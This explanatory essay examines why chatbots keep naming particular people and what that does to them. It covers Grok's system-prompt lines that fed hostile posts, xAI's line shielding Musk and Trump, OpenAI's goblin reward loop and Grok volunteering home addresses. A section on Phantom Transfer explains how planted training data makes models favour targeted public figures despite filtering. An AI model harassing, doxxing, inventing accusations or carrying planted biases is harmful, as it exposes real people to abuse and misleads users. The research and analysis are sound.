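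None of the three lines contains anyone's name. But suppose a thread is jeering at the deputy mayor over the parking contract, and someone tags Grok for its opinion. The first line makes Grok freer to offend, and the second tells it to match the thread's tone, which here is jeering. The third tells it to add something lively that the post doesn't already contain, and a new insult does that better than a summary. In a thread about tomatoes, the same lines would probably produce a cheerful remark about tomatoes. The attack therefore depends on both the thread, which provides the target, and the system prompt, which shapes how Grok responds. Bobek and colleagues found that most requests to Grok come inside existing threads, so there was usually a tone for it to match.

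This accounts well for the posts about Will Stancil, in which users supplied both his name and the hostility. The three lines could explain the sneer at Cindy Steinberg's surname, but not why Grok gave that name to a woman in an unrelated video.

Such lines will rarely cause a fixation in the strict sense, because each thread has a different victim and no one person's mention rate has to rise. An investigator would see many people abused in a similar style but would not find their names in the system prompt.

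The episode also shows how easily an outsider can blame the wrong line. Two days after the posts, Willison reasonably guessed from the published prompt that the cause was an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims and another to treat the media as biased. xAI's tests pointed to different lines, which he couldn't have seen. But xAI published no counts, so it isn't clear how much each line contributed or whether any of them was enough alone.

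Willison also quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that the prompt fully explained the behavior because small prompt changes don't push other companies' models into racism. His objection is reasonable, since ablation can show that the lines were necessary in Grok, but the same lines might make another model cheeky at worst. In that case, rewriting the prompt would stop the posts but leave the underlying weakness in Grok's weights.

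### An instruction that named Musk and Trump

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt that, unlike the three July lines, named real people. The instruction was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. The line was among the instructions for using search results, according to The Decoder (2025), so it affected what Grok took from the pages it found.

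The line was meant to make Grok less likely to name Musk or Trump when a user asked who spreads misinformation on X, even where sources supported naming them. But it also put both names in the system prompt for conversations that had nothing to do with them. Nobody seems to have checked whether Grok mentioned either man more often in unrelated answers while the line was in force.

xAI's Igor Babuschkin said that the employee responsible had come from OpenAI and hadn't asked anyone, and that Musk wasn't involved. He took the quick removal of the line as proof that open prompts work. In February they did, because anybody could read the offending sentence. In May the behaviour gave the change away before xAI had begun publishing its prompts on GitHub, and in July the published prompts were missing the lines that mattered.

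### Telling a model not to mention someone

An operator whose chatbot keeps bringing up the deputy mayor might add "do not mention the deputy mayor" to the system prompt, much as OpenAI did with goblins. This puts the name into every conversation, including the great majority where it would not have come up otherwise. Models tend to copy words from their context, so the instruction could in principle cause the mentions it forbids.

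*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) reported that naming a topic in the prompt made models more likely to mention it, even when the prompt included an instruction not to. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested nine open models on 5,000 prompts that gave a topic, forbade a word and then added up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The forbidden word was most likely to rebound when the added text was about a related subject, and least likely when it repeated what was already in the prompt. They disabled attention heads one at a time and found that 15 to 20, out of more than a thousand, typically accounted for at least 80% of the rebound.

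Their main comparison has a weakness, however. They compared the word's probability soon after the instruction with its probability after the longest added text, when the instruction's effect had presumably faded. Any recent use of a word can make it more probable, so part of the rebound may be unrelated to the words "do not mention". Several of the models were also small or old, and GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newest, showed little or no rebound.

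An operator needs to know what happens with the instruction and without it. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, made that comparison on one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each of 2,500 prompts called for a one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and the instruction forbade the natural answer, in this case "Paris". Rana first measured P₀, the probability that the model would give the word if nothing forbade it, then sampled 16 answers per prompt with the instruction in place. This formula fits the chance that an answer broke the rule:

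p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

It gives about 5% for a word the model would almost never have used and 45% for one it would almost always have used. The measured rates were similar, at 5% for prompts with P₀ below 0.2 and 44% for those with P₀ of 0.8 or above.

Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's top answer still contained the forbidden word, which happened with 624 prompts. In 27% of these, the instruction had made the word more probable. In 40%, it had made the word clearly less probable, but not by enough, and in the rest it had changed the probability little. The model gave the forbidden word more attention than the "do not" in 93% of successes and 90% of failures, so this imbalance can't explain why some prompts failed and others didn't, although it is a popular explanation.

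The results for unlikely words are the most relevant to a stray name, such as that of a deputy mayor who turns up in 2% of answers. Among the 1,004 prompts with P₀ below 0.2, the instruction lowered the word's probability by an average of 2 percentage points in the 942 successes and raised it by 41 points in the 62 failures. Averaged over all 1,004, the word was very slightly more probable than with no instruction. The instruction worked far better on words the model was already likely to use, cutting the probability by about 56 points on average where P₀ was 0.8 or more.

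Those figures may not apply directly to a chatbot, though. Rana's forbidden word was always the best answer to the question, and the model had to replace it with another single word. A model asked for a soup recipe has no reason to name the deputy mayor and has many other things it can write. Larger models may also follow such instructions better. Nobody has published the same comparison for a real person's name in the system prompt of a current commercial chatbot.

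Telling a model what to do seems to work better than telling it what not to do. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models followed a rule more than 99% of the time when it matched their usual way of writing code, and markedly less often when it conflicted with it. "Use X" also appeared easier to follow than "do not use Y". Training can help too. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* proposed it as a way to get models to avoid one topic and discuss an alternative.

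Rana suggests, but has not tested, forbidding a category without naming the specific word. For the deputy mayor, the instruction might be "mention real people only when the question calls for them". This wording would also keep the deputy mayor's name out of a prompt that users may be able to read.

xAI used wording of this kind in July 2025, when Grok 4 was finding an offensive surname for itself on the web. Unlike the company's line about Musk's opinions, the new instruction left out the name it was meant to stop. It told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching in such cases. xAI later added the words "even when asked", so the first version probably hadn't been enough.

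## Names and habits learned in training

If ablation shows that the deputy mayor's name comes from the model's weights, the developer can't fix the problem by deleting a sentence, as xAI did with its system prompts. It has to work out which part of training produced the habit, often months after that training ended. The most detailed public account of such a search concerns a habit of mentioning goblins.

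### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar and staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the model's launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

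GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise. This time the company found that the words were clustered among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, whose system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many goblins as the average response elsewhere:

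(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

A playful prompt might account for much of that gap. But mentions of goblins had also become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was a cause. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written to the same task during training, with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score answers with creature words higher.

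That still didn't explain the goblins in answers to other users, because training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI therefore tracked the mention rate during training with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. As an invented example, if goblins went from 2% to 6% of Nerdy answers, they might go from 0.02% to 0.06% of ordinary ones. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so a change that makes a word more likely under one prompt can easily make it more likely under others.

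OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a goblin.
3. The model writes goblins more often in its later training answers.
4. OpenAI uses some of those answers as examples for fine-tuning.
5. The fine-tuned model writes goblins more readily still.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. This alone could remove at most about two thirds of the goblin mentions, because the rest came from answers written without that personality. OpenAI therefore also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone found the cause, so these fixes came too late for it. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did.

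Employees noticed this as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there as a stopgap. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction bans mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Such instructions can backfire, and OpenAI published no figures on how well this one worked.

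This is a company's account of its own fault, but it is persuasive because the clustering, the reward's preference and the parallel rise all support the same explanation. It doesn't include the most direct test, which would be to train the same model twice, with and without the Nerdy reward. It also gives no mention rate for a model trained entirely after the repairs.

### Where the first goblins came from

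A reward can make a model use the word "goblin" more often only if the model already uses it sometimes. The feedback loop OpenAI describes starts with playful answers that already contain the word, and critics soon pointed out that this doesn't explain why it was there, or why the model wrote about goblins rather than dragons. One suggested source is a blog post in which Simon Willison called GPT-5 his "Research Goblin", but people had noticed goblins in April 2025, months before that post, and OpenAI itself says the habit "may have started earlier" than GPT-5.1. Another possible source is engineers' old habit of blaming gremlins for unexplained faults. Nobody has published a test of either idea.

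A company investigating why its chatbot keeps mentioning a particular person might find the reward that made the name common, remove it and see the mentions fall. It might still not learn why the model first wrote the name.

### Whether a person's name could spread the same way

No published case shows a reward signal causing a fixation on a real person, so whether one could is a matter of inference. The arithmetic of training gives some guidance. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a widely used method in which the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, often eight, and another model acts as judge and scores them. The training software converts each score into an *advantage*:

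advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

It then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Suppose seven answers about lentil soup score 6, and the eighth, which ends with a lively remark about the deputy mayor, scores 7. The eighth has an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If the remark had added only a tenth of a point, the advantages would be the same, because the formula divides by the spread of the scores. A judge's slight preference can have a large effect when the answers are otherwise equally good. Real answers differ in many other ways, which weakens the effect, and OpenAI doesn't say in its account whether it used this method.

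The judge can favour a name only if it appears in at least one of the eight answers. If the model mentions someone in 1% of its answers, about 7.7% of the groups of eight will include a mention. If it mentions them in one answer in 100,000, only about 0.008% will. Goblins fit into more answers than a deputy mayor does, since a writer can compare almost any software bug or late train to a goblin. A judge would also be more likely to treat a stranger's name as a mistake and mark the answer down.

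The people most at risk are probably those the model already mentions in passing. For example, rewarding a scholarly personality might favour answers that end with a quotation, and the model might keep quoting the same living author. A judge might also reward answers that name an expert because the name makes them look well informed.

The later steps of the loop would work much the same way for names. Fine-tuning on a model's own answers would pass on a habit of mentioning an author as readily as a habit of mentioning goblins, and a developer who found the problem late could release a second model with the same habit.

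Kim and Choi tested whether a judge's preference can pass to a model when the preferred thing is never named. They used two small models, each judged by a copy of itself that had been instructed or further trained to prefer one animal, such as elephants. The models wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and were barred from naming the animals. After 80 training steps, Kim and Choi compared each model with one whose judge preferred a different animal. In 17 of 46 usable set-ups, the model had clearly shifted towards its judge's animal.

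The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in many cases the model's actual answers barely changed. The researchers detected no transfer when the judges came from a different model family.

They also tried telling the judge to hate the animal, and the effect still appeared in three of six set-ups. They concluded that the judge's bias came mostly from having the animal's name in its instructions, whatever attitude the instructions expressed. If the same holds for people, a developer who tells a judge to penalise praise of the deputy mayor could introduce a bias involving the deputy mayor, but nobody has tested this.

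### Invented names and the real people who have them

The recurring names that researchers have measured best are fictional. Of the 20,000 stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected, 88.3% contained at least one of their eleven stock words, such as "clockmaker". The overall rate for Elias, 26.5%, hides big differences between the models. This table shows how often three names occurred per million words:

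| Source | Elias | Mara | Elara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 48 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 10,752 | 0.5 | 153 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 899 | 10,718 | 110 |
| OLMo 7B Thinking | 893 | 85 | 6,626 |
| Contemporary novels | 2.7 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

Claude rarely used any of these names, but it titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Elias appeared in only about a quarter of all the stories, so Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named ‘Elias Thorne’?* was wrong to report that Elias the lighthouse keeper appeared in two thirds of them.

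The stock words became more common in the later stages of OLMo 3's training data. They appeared in 3.0% of the stories used as fine-tuning examples, 8.0% of those used to teach the model to prefer one answer over another, and 10.9% of those used in reinforcement learning, which relies on reward signals. Many of the other stories featured copyrighted characters or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from such material and towards the "safest" stories, but they leave the idea for others to test. If they are right, Elias became common in the same way as the goblins, as a side effect of training for a different quality.

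For *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked nine versions of Claude, ten of GPT and one of Gemini to invent scientists and other professionals, using 30 prompts for each kind of request. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, named its expert Elena Vasquez in 66% of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93%, while GPT's most common name, Elara Voss, peaked at 23%.

The name Elena Vasquez was down to 6% by Claude Sonnet 4.6. With only 30 prompts, the true rates could be about 49% to 81% for the older model and 1% to 22% for the newer one, so the fall is real but its size is uncertain. Brzozowski and Chung take the fall as evidence that Anthropic was actively suppressing the name, but ordinary changes in training data could have had the same effect.

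They also report that Claude tends to produce certain names together, most often pairing Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen. The pattern is weak in Claude Sonnet 4. When asked for two experts, it used her name in 60% of answers and his in 30%, so the two would appear together in 18% of answers by chance. They did in 23%. The evidence is stronger across all nine versions, where the names appeared together about 26 times, compared with 13 expected by chance.

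The study began with an earlier invented name, Dr Elena Rodriguez, which kept turning up when Brzozowski and colleagues examined models fine-tuned on text Claude had written about five unrelated subjects. Claude had used the name in the training data for all five, and the other models had learned it from there. This is the closest published parallel to a person's name going through steps 4 and 5 of OpenAI's loop, though Rodriguez was fictional and the name passed between different models.

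Brzozowski and Chung point out that there are real people called Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. A chatbot that writes a story about a fictional Dr Vasquez isn't fixating on a real person, but it becomes a problem when someone publishes the text as fact. On Zenodo, a public research repository, they found 1,655 records of papers from journals that don't exist. Most were dated between 2020 and 2023, but almost all had been registered in March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, even though the researchers had searched by journal title, not by author.

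Similar names have spread beyond academic papers. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* traced that name to self-published books, YouTube and fake news sites, and Gizmodo mentions a handbook on alternative cancer treatments credited to Elias Thorne. A 404 Media article excerpted in beSpacific's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (2026) describes a company that sold AI-generated medical research as human work and listed Elena Vasquez as its founder. The company removed her after the reporter's story came out.

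A real doctor called Elias Thorne could easily find the cancer handbook when searching his own name, and a chatbot with web search might then describe him as its author. Cindy Steinberg's namesake apparently had a similar problem. Brzozowski and Chung searched for real people who matched the name, field and employer in each of their cases and found none, so harm to real people is plausible but not yet documented in those cases.

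Banning the names doesn't solve the problem completely. Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured repetition as the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name:

P = (sum of c × (c − 1) over all names) ÷ (N × (N − 1))

Here c is the number of characters with a given name and N is the total number of characters. The average was 7.3%. Telling each model not to use its 20 most frequent names cut this to about 1.6%, and most of the remainder came from other names that the models began to repeat, such as "Hemlock" for Gemma. A vague instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help. The ban also led models to use more made-up names. In English stories, the share of first names found in the US register fell from 52% to 20%. Made-up names make the stories less natural, but they presumably lower the chance that a recurring name belongs to a real person.

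### Kevin Roose and press coverage as training data

A model can also learn a real person's name from news coverage in its training data. The best-known example is the journalist Kevin Roose. In 2023 he published a long, strange conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, and many other outlets covered it. For months afterwards, readers sent him screenshots of other chatbots making hostile remarks about him. In a Longreads excerpt from his 2024 article, he concludes that the systems had learned to associate his name with Sydney's demise.

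The users had asked about Kevin Roose, so this wasn't fixation. In the most vivid example, someone asked a version of Meta's Llama 3 how it felt about him "these days", and it replied with a rant ending "I hate Kevin Roose". Meta had no part in the Bing chatbot and released Llama 3 more than a year later, so public writing about the episode is a plausible common source of the hostility. But a question about feelings invites an emotional answer, and the excerpt doesn't show how the model answered the same question about other journalists. A chatbot with web search could also have found the coverage during the conversation rather than learning it in training.

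Roose took the hostility to mean that the systems saw him as a threat. The web developer Baldur Bjarnason disagreed and argued that a chatbot which claims to hate Roose is only repeating the most common response to him online. Bjarnason's explanation is better than Roose's, though nobody seems to have counted what people online say about Roose. In Roose's New York Times article *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024), Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech told him that text a model has memorised is "memorialized in the language model". Roose also tried to improve what chatbots said about him, which "worked, sort of", according to his website.

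*Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on artificial documents containing false claims and found that the models learned the claims about equally well whether or not the source seemed credible. If ordinary web pages work the same way, a sneering forum post about someone could influence a model about as much as a careful newspaper report. But the experiment's documents were written to support the same claim, while real coverage of a person usually includes disagreement.

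News stories about a fixation could help prolong it. If enough articles reported that a chatbot kept naming a particular deputy mayor, later models trained on those articles might learn to connect that name with chatbots. The name would be most likely to come up when users asked about AI faults, where it might be relevant, and much less likely when they asked for a recipe.

### Training data planted on purpose

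Somebody could also try to change a model's attitude to a person by planting material in its training data. Draganov, Dur and colleagues tested this in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) with four targets, including Ronald Reagan and Joseph Stalin. They made fine-tuning data meant to make a model fond of the target, then removed every reference to the target that their filters detected. After training, they asked each model 50 variants of "Name your favourite ..." and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean data hardly ever named it.

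The planted data still worked on most models, though unevenly. For Reagan, the success rate in three other models ranged from 6% to 96%. In another experiment, the researchers targeted 30 public figures, including scientists, athletes and activists, and raised the mention rate for many of them. They could not reliably predict whose rate would change most.

Filtering the training data had surprisingly little effect. GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of answers when the researchers removed a random tenth of the data. It still named him in 64% when they told another model how the attack worked and whom it targeted, then had that model remove suspicious examples. Having a model rewrite every example lowered the figure only to 60%. A developer who deletes every training example containing a person's name, much as OpenAI filtered out creature words, therefore can't be sure of removing a preference that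 someone has planted. An accidental habit may be easier to remove, since nobody has tried to hide it.

These results show favouritism more than fixation. Reagan is a relevant answer to a question about a favourite president, and Draganov and colleagues didn't count how often he came up in answers to unrelated questions. An attacker would also have to get the data into a developer's training set. No documented case of a chatbot singling someone out has been traced to planted data.

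Asking the finished model directly about its preferences was a better check than filtering. A judging model flagged something odd in every such test of the models with a simple planted preference, and in 30% of tests of a clean model. Direct questioning worked much less well when the preference appeared only in certain contexts. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished the altered models from the clean one in either case.

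### What a name looks like inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) describes finding millions of patterns, called *features*, in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, each corresponding to a concept. One became active whenever the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge or saw a picture of it. Anthropic increased the strength of this feature and let the public talk to the modified model for 24 hours.

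In simplified form, turning up a feature means adding to the activations at each step:

new activations = old activations + α × v

Here v is the pattern for the bridge and α sets how strongly it is added. Because the addition doesn't depend on what the user asks, the bridge influences every answer. When a user asked how to spend $10, Claude suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge. Anthropic says most of the model's replies began to mention the bridge, even where it wasn't directly relevant.

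The demonstration shows that one overactive feature alone can cause constant mentions, without an instruction in the system prompt or extra training examples. A feature for a person could presumably have the same effect. But Anthropic changed the model by hand, and the experiment gives no evidence that ordinary training would ever amplify a single feature that much.

Training can produce a weaker effect of this kind. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on artificial documents about a single subject, such as false tips for baking cakes. The training set was typically 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Comparing the models' activations before and after training revealed a bias towards that subject. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduced the bias.

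A developer could adapt this comparison to a person's name. If the deputy mayor started to appear after a round of fine-tuning, the developer could run the same lentil questions through the old and new models and check whether the difference in their activations was related to the town hall. If it was, the developer could then search that round's training data for documents about local politics. The trace would probably be fainter than in the experiments, because companies usually fine-tune their chatbots on many subjects at once.

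## What it does to the person named, and what they can do

A developer needs to know where a name comes from to remove it, but the person named will usually care more about what the chatbot said, who read it and what those readers might do next. The mention rate would be the same whether the fixation consisted of polite references to the deputy mayor's job or false accusations with a home address attached.

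### Judging how serious a case is

The content of the answer matters most, because it determines how much repetition adds to the harm:

| What the answer says about the target | Invented example | What repetition adds |
|---|---|---|
| Something neutral and true | It names the deputy mayor in a soup recipe | Nearly everything, since one mention does almost nothing |
| Something false and damaging | It says that the deputy mayor took a bribe | More people who may believe it |
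| Something true but private | It gives the deputy mayor's home address | Less, since one reader can do most of the damage |
| A threat or encouragement to violence | It suggests that somebody should hurt the deputy mayor | A greater chance of reaching someone who would |

The next factor is the size of the audience, though who is in it can matter more. A false story about a nurse does far more harm if her employer reads it than if ten thousand strangers abroad do. An answer in a private chat normally reaches one person, while a public reply on X can spread further through screenshots.

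Whether the person named is a public figure affects the judgement in two ways. A deputy mayor has to put up with discussion of a parking contract, but not with publication of their home address. Well-known people are also better able to reply, and readers already know something about them, whereas a chatbot's remark about a private person may be all a reader ever learns about them.

Finally, an investigator should ask whether a hostile reader could use the answer to find or contact the person named. An address, a workplace or a phone number makes that much easier than a surname and an opinion do.

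These considerations don't combine into a single score. One answer that gives the address of someone hiding from a violent former partner is worse than a million that mention the deputy mayor's job, so a company that ranked its faults by mention rate would fix them in the wrong order.

### A thousand mentions a day

Suppose an invented chatbot gives 10 million answers a day and names the deputy mayor in one of every 10,000:

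10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000 mentions a day, or 365,000 a year

Individual users would hardly notice. Someone who asks ten questions a day would see the name about once every 1,000 days.

Suppose the chatbot has a million users, spread evenly over a country of 50 million people, who each ask ten questions a day. If the deputy mayor's town has 50,000 inhabitants, about 1,000 of them use the chatbot, and one of them sees the deputy mayor's name each day. If the answers include a false story about a bribe, those 365 answers a year could do more damage than all the ones shown elsewhere, because the people reading them vote in the town and may know the deputy mayor personally.

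If a chatbot reveals someone's home address, even a very small proportion of dangerous readers matters. If one reader in 100,000 would misuse the address, 1,000 mentions a day would reach such a person about every 100 days.

### When a chatbot gives out private details

In February 2026 Grok publicly gave the legal name and birthdate of Siri Dahl, an adult performer who uses a stage name, although nobody had asked for them. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443*, Dahl said she had worked to keep both private. She reported that accounts impersonating her then appeared, along with reposts of stolen content under her legal name.

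The database entry relies on a Mashable summary of reporting by 404 Media, so this is essentially one news organisation's account. It doesn't prove that the impersonators got the name from Grok, though the timing makes that likely. There is also no sign that Grok brought Dahl up in unrelated conversations. The case shows how serious a single disclosure can be, because even if xAI deleted the post, people would still know her name.

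In December 2025, the technology site Futurism tested how readily Grok would give out such details. Dupré reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that the site gave the free web version the names of 33 people who weren't public figures, with prompts as short as a name and the word "address". For ten of them, Grok immediately returned a correct, current home address. It gave a correct but outdated address for seven more and an accurate work address for another four. It flatly refused only once. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests.

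These disclosures were all prompted, so they don't show how often Grok names people unasked. But Grok frequently added details that Futurism hadn't requested, including phone numbers, email addresses and lists of relatives with their addresses. Those relatives are in much the same position as people a chatbot mentions unprompted, since nobody had asked about them. In a dozen cases Grok also returned details of the wrong people, often a list of people with similar names, which could send a stalker to a stranger's home.

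Much of this information was already for sale. Futurism's screenshots attributed some of the addresses to a *data broker*, a company that collects and sells personal information. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) explains why it still matters if a chatbot repeats them. Finding an address in paper records means knowing roughly where the target lives, visiting a government office and perhaps waiting for a copy. With a data broker, a name and an approximate age are often enough. Sherman writes that abusers have used such services for decades to find, stalk and even murder people, and that most of the victims are women.

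If a chatbot volunteered an address, the reader wouldn't have to search for the target, or even have heard of them.

### When a chatbot invents an accusation

In 2023 ChatGPT named the law professor Jonathan Turley in answer to a general question about misconduct by law professors. It falsely accused him of serious misconduct and cited a Washington Post article. Turley explained in a blog post, quoted in 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, that the newspaper never published the article, the trip on which the misconduct supposedly happened never took place, and he had never taught at the university in question.

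Nobody had asked about Turley, but he would have been relevant to the question if the accusation had been true. A reader therefore couldn't have known from the answer alone that he didn't belong in it. The mistake would be easier to notice if, for example, a soup recipe named a deputy mayor. The invented article made it even harder to notice, because a citation from a well-known newspaper can make checking seem unnecessary.

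Turley told 404 Media that he hadn't sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. He learned of the accusation and, as a regular television commentator, could rebut it in public. A private person might never hear of such a claim and would have far fewer ways to answer it.

A chatbot's answers can also lead to threats, as happened with the posts about Will Stancil, though hostile users had asked for those posts.

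### Is a harmless mention a harm?

If the chatbot only ever says, correctly, that the deputy mayor is the deputy mayor, one can reasonably argue that it harms nobody. Each reader learns a minor public fact and probably forgets it, and politicians spend money to make their names familiar. This generally wouldn't count as harm in law either. In England and Wales, even a damaging statement is defamatory only if it causes or is likely to cause serious harm to someone's reputation. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects claimants to struggle to meet this requirement when few people saw an answer and those readers doubted it. A neutral, true statement is much further from meeting it. Treating every unprompted mention as a harm might also push companies to block names altogether, which would stop residents from asking about the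 deputy mayor when they needed to.

If a name keeps turning up where it doesn't belong, some readers will assume there is a reason. They may search for the person or ask the chatbot why it mentioned them, and a language model can easily make up an answer. A harmless fixation could therefore lead to false claims without anyone intending it. Strangers may also start contacting the person. A real person named Cindy Steinberg reportedly had to issue a statement, though the remarks in that case were far from neutral.

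Repeated mentions also make a person less obscure, whatever readers think of that person. Obscurity protects most people to some extent, and someone who has left public life or moved away from an abuser may depend on it. The person named never agreed to the publicity and has no setting to turn it off.

Constant mention by a chatbot can harm a private person even when every word is true, while a deputy mayor would probably suffer no more than embarrassment. This judgement is based on reasoning, since nobody has documented a fixation made up entirely of neutral mentions.

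### Suing for defamation in the United States

Defamation law covers false statements that damage a reputation, so it doesn't help someone whose real address a chatbot has revealed. Even when a chatbot makes a false accusation, it is difficult to prove that the statement was published, that the defendant was at fault, and that a reader could take it seriously.

*Publication* means the statement reached somebody other than the person suing. The level of *fault* that must be proved depends on who is suing. A private individual usually has to show at least negligence, while a public figure has to prove *actual malice*, which means the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The evidence of actual malice also has to be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than in most civil cases.

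All three came up in Walters v. OpenAI, apparently the first lawsuit to accuse a chatbot of defamation, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT falsely said the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host connected with the foundation, of a financial crime. Riehl hadn't asked about Walters, and the real suit had nothing to do with him, so the mention was unprompted, although only Riehl received it.

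OpenAI argued, among other things, that a chatbot's answer to a user doesn't count as publication, as Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* explains. On 19 May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company on three other grounds. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) sets them out.

The court held first that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken ChatGPT's output as a statement of fact. He had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT made mistakes, knew it sometimes invented things, and established within 90 minutes that it had done so here.

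Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would produce false statements. The court replied that this would make developers liable for every error, however careful they were. It also found no actual malice, relying partly on unchallenged expert evidence about OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors.

Walters also failed on damages. He admitted he had suffered no actual loss, and he couldn't get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

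Goldman thinks the case was too weak to settle much, but he points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, there is little point in suing over a chatbot's false statements. The reasoning about Riehl may not apply to a typical fixation, though, because he was a journalist checking a document and had good reason to be suspicious. Someone who asks about lentils has no particular reason to check an aside about a bribe, and may remember it but forget where it came from.

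### Why the Starbuck case has gone further

The activist Robby Starbuck has sued two companies over false statements by their AI systems. He sued Meta in April 2025, settled that August, and then advised the company on bias in AI. In October 2025 he sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements, most of which accused him of crimes or other serious misconduct. Google doesn't argue that the statements are true. On 24 July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

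At this stage, Delaware courts ask only whether a claim could possibly succeed, assuming the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Google defamed anyone. It lets the case proceed to *discovery*, in which each side can demand evidence from the other.

Starbuck's main evidence of publication is that, he says, Google's AI reported giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was relying on a system he accused of constant falsehoods. Adams accepted that the AI might track its users and report the number correctly. But a chatbot normally has no access to a count of what it has told other people, so such a precise figure is very probably made up. Google's logs would be much better evidence, and Starbuck may get access to them through discovery. Adams warned in a footnote that Starbuck might find it hard to prove who received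 the statements.

His evidence of fault includes another supposed admission, that Google deliberately engineered its AI to damage people whose politics its executives disliked. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines this theory, which Adams had called "sensational" but declined to reject before discovery. A model's statements about its developers' intentions are unreliable, so this admission is no better evidence than the user count.

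The letters Starbuck sent are stronger evidence. He had complained on X about an earlier Google chatbot in December 2023 and February 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements in the lawsuit came after those letters. In Walters, there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false. Starbuck can argue that Google knew and did nothing. He still has to show that the people responsible for the output had that knowledge, because a company can't have a state of mind of its own. The contents of the letters also aren't in evidence yet.

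Adams also refused to rule on Google's disclaimers, because the record didn't show which warnings appeared to which users. Under Delaware law, Starbuck doesn't have to prove that any reader believed the statements. That rule would help someone a chatbot keeps bringing up, who could hardly find out what thousands of strangers believed.

### Courts in Germany have been less forgiving

German courts have given less weight to the argument that users should know AI can make mistakes. *German Courts Reshape Data Protection Landscape* (2026) reports that in late May 2026 a Munich court held Google responsible for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries it displays above search results. According to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews*, the court rejected Google's argument that people generally understand that AI answers may be wrong and need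 checking. It reasoned that the summaries made new claims that weren't in the search results, and that only Google could correct them.

A Hamburg court ruled on Grok's false statement that a German association received government money. According to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), the ruling makes operators liable for their chatbots' false or defamatory statements if the public can see them. That covers Grok's posts on X, but doesn't clearly extend to an answer in a private chat.

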